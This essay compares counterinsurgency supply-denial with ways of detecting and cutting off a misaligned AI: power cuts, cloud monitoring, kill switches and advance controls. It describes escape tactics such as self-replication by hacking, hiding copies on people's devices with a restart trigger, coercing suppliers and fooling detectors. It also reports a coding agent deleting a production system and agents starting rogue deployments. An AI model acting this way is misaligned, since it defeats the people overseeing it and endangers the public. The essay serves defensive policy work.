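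Companies have good commercial reasons to reduce what their AI systems need, such as by making models smaller, automating repairs and building power plants beside data centres. A private power plant can help defenders shut down the site without blacking out nearby homes, but the grid operator can no longer cut the site's power. A manual emergency switch, which Gruetzemacher recommends for large power facilities, would keep that benefit and still let people cut the power.

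Cutting an opponent's supplies can also lead it to adapt to having less. Malaya's guerrillas grew more of their own food after resettlement, though the gardens tied them down and took them away from their targets. Learning to run on fewer chips wouldn't obviously hold an AI back in this way. Cotra mentions that AI systems might compress themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. A partial cut that leaves a capable AI running may therefore become less effective each month.

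A misaligned AI's suppliers should be easier to turn against it than the villagers who fed guerrillas. Those villagers generally knew whom they were feeding, and many did it because they feared for their lives. A cloud company renting chips to a misaligned AI might not know who its customer was, and would have good reason to close the account once told. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI could hack cameras and private messages to blackmail people, so some suppliers might be coerced much as villagers were. But the AI would have to find and threaten each of them, and most of its suppliers would be companies with lawyers and security staff.

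### Can defenders find it?

Searching for a misaligned AI is in one respect much easier than searching a jungle for guerrillas, because large data centres are few and hard to hide. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with 14 experts in AI, security and investigation to examine how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They think the most reliable place to look is the traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that uses such a model has to contact one of these companies for every step of its reasoning, much as guerrillas had to come to the village fence for rice.

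This works less well as people run more models on their own machines, where outsiders see very little. Most of the cloud companies that can observe the traffic are not currently looking for dangerous AI.

The identification problem remains, because people can know where the chips are without knowing which programs on them are misaligned. An AI that a company has authorised has a real account, a real job and a valid reason to use the network. Bollinger and colleagues think this kind of AI is the nearer threat, because it needs only abilities that AI systems already have.

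Their experts put most trust in two warning signs: an AI doing far more than its task requires, and an AI using great skill for a trivial purpose. Neither sign proves misalignment. In December 2025 a coding agent fixing a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the whole system customers were using, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues describe that agent as working as designed. A careful misaligned AI might also show neither sign. The Lawfare article points out that trusted insiders who understand the checks on them can influence what those checks find, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that developers train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour.

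A hypothetical example shows how much selectivity matters. A region has 1,000 AI systems, 10 of them misaligned. A test catches 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless systems, or about 20. Defenders who trust the test shut down about 29 systems, fewer than a third of them misaligned, which is still far better than shutting down all 1,000. If the test wrongly flagged 30 percent of the harmless systems, defenders would have to shut down about 306 systems to catch the same 9.

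Better detection reduces the need for a blanket shutdown, just as better intelligence reduced the number of civilians a government had to move in Zhukov's model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators that an AI may be escaping control, and separates theoretical behaviour from documented behaviour. Officials could use these indicators to match their response to the evidence.

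Asking the public to help could make the response to a misaligned AI less selective. Smith and colleagues report that players in two runs of the RAND exercise discussed how the public should respond to the AI. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its response.

### How fast would a cut work?

Food denial in Malaya took months to produce results because guerrillas hid supplies and could live on very little. A computer stops within moments of losing power. This speed should be one of the defenders' biggest advantages, but they may not be able to use it at present.

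*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. On-site backup power is another obstacle. In two recent events, it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. An AI could run on backup generators much as the guerrillas lived on hidden food dumps, so cutting grid power would achieve nothing unless the cut outlasted the generators' fuel.

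Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials have already identified. In that case, the quickest method is for the data centre's own staff to turn off the machines. A cut that takes minutes with the operator's help could take far longer without it.

### Can the AI replace what it loses?

Guerrillas have to find, train and feed recruits, but an AI can add a fully trained copy of itself wherever it can send a file and find suitable hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AI agents can now copy themselves by breaking into other computers, and warns that there would be "no single off switch" for copies that had spread. It also cites the AI Security Institute, a British government body, whose measure of the ability to self-replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023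 and 2025. The institute has not seen a model spontaneously try to replicate in its tests.

The one missed system in the example above is much more serious if it can copy itself. If the number of copies doubles every day, there are more than ten misaligned systems again after four days. A guerrilla army that lost nine-tenths of its members would need years to recover, if it ever did.

The copies still need chips, though. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the most capable models may need specialised equipment that an escaped AI would struggle to find. This is a good reason to prefer cutting off supplies, as counterinsurgents do, over hunting down every copy. Defenders probably can't delete every stolen file, but they might keep the copies from getting enough chips to do serious harm.

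METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides the best evidence on how well an AI could survive a response. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. The companies could withdraw from the assessment without METR disclosing it, which makes it a weaker check on them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion may now be too reassuring.

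Supplies beyond the defenders' reach would matter as much to an AI as a sanctuary does to guerrillas. They could include a data centre in a country that refuses to help, stolen cryptocurrency, or thousands of hacked home computers. In Zhukov's model, rebels with enough outside resources survive even if the government moves every civilian. By the same reasoning, a country could shut down all its own data centres and still fail to cut off the AI. It might gain more from an agreement with one other country that has many advanced chips than from a stricter shutdown at home.

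Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The headline of Hale's report (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes one objection, that the superintelligences would come from the United States. This is a fair objection to relying on a British switch alone, but an American AI might still use British data centres, so it is a weaker objection to having one.

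### Who can hold out longer?

Cutting shared infrastructure hurts both sides, so it helps the defenders only if they can manage without it better than the AI can. In Zhukov's model, a government with no outside resources can at most buy time by moving civilians. Similarly, a society with no fallback systems could turn off its networks, but hunger or the loss of medical care would soon force it to turn them back on.

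Fallback systems give defenders time, just as reserves and revenue gave time to governments fighting insurgents. If a hospital can keep paper records and run its own generator for two weeks, officials can leave the regional network off for that long. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) argues that organisations need fallback plans now because a kill switch could disrupt everyday work around the world.

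The AI may still benefit from waiting. Hungry guerrillas had to come out of the jungle, and soldiers waited for them on the paths. An AI that is still running might also expose itself by opening new accounts or breaking into new machines to replace what it has lost. But a copy stored on a disk needs nothing. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on many people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments are reported to be restoring their networks. The MNLA survived for decades in Thailand but aged and shrank, whereas a stored copy would be just as capable when it was restarted.

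Defenders would therefore need to use the shutdown to find and remove hidden copies. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode" to check them. The surest method he mentions is to replace the networks and computers altogether, though he doubts anyone would do this unless the disaster were close to existential.

The most important moral difference between resettlement and disconnecting an AI is how much they harm people. Engineers can disconnect a data centre without burning anyone's house or moving a family into a camp. Nobody in Malaya or Algeria could cut off the guerrillas with so little harm. A wider shutdown could still kill people who depend on powered medical equipment, clean water or regular food deliveries. Cutting off a service before its replacement worked would repeat the mistake of governments that moved people before they had food and housing for them.

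People may also react to a shutdown by making the next one harder. A company that has lost its AI tools for a week may buy ones that it can run on its own computers and that nobody else can turn off. That would be sensible for the company, but officials would be able to monitor less and would have fewer places to cut off a misaligned AI. Ellsberg made a similar objection to harsh measures against villagers.

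### Is it better to set up controls in advance?

Malaya's government issued identity cards before it built most of the New Villages. Rationing would have been much harder if officials had started registering people during a food-denial operation. Checking cloud customers and registering advanced chips in advance could similarly make it easier to cut off a misaligned AI.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes how emergency shutdown systems might work at each layer of AI technology. It notes that refineries and chemical plants already have systems that stop a process when conditions become dangerous. An AI version would be harder to design because a misaligned AI might try to get around it.

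Controls set up in advance have two large advantages over cutting off an AI after it is discovered. They can work during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable AI escapes and before it builds up backup copies and suppliers. Their mistakes also do less harm. A cloud company that wrongly asks a customer for more identification delays that customer's work by a day, while officials who wrongly cut power to a city may kill people.

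Preparations against a misaligned AI burden everyone, including the great majority whose AI systems are harmless. An AI can also study them before it acts, whereas the Soviet police in Ukraine could arrive at night without warning. Gruetzemacher thinks visible preparations would help to deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* expresses doubt that an uncontrolled AI would respond to threats. Governments could publish who has the authority to order a shutdown but keep secret how they would find hidden copies, which would preserve some surprise whether or not deterrence works.

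Officials will still need to cut off some AIs after discovering them, because no set of controls will stop everything. They can aim these cuts at a known system and impose the burden only when there is a reason to. But Colgan and colleagues find that current American proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI, with too little detail on how to carry out the decision. People who discover an AI copying itself may have only days to act, whereas Malaya's government could spend more than a year adding wire and lights to its settlements because the guerrillas couldn't multiply in the meantime.
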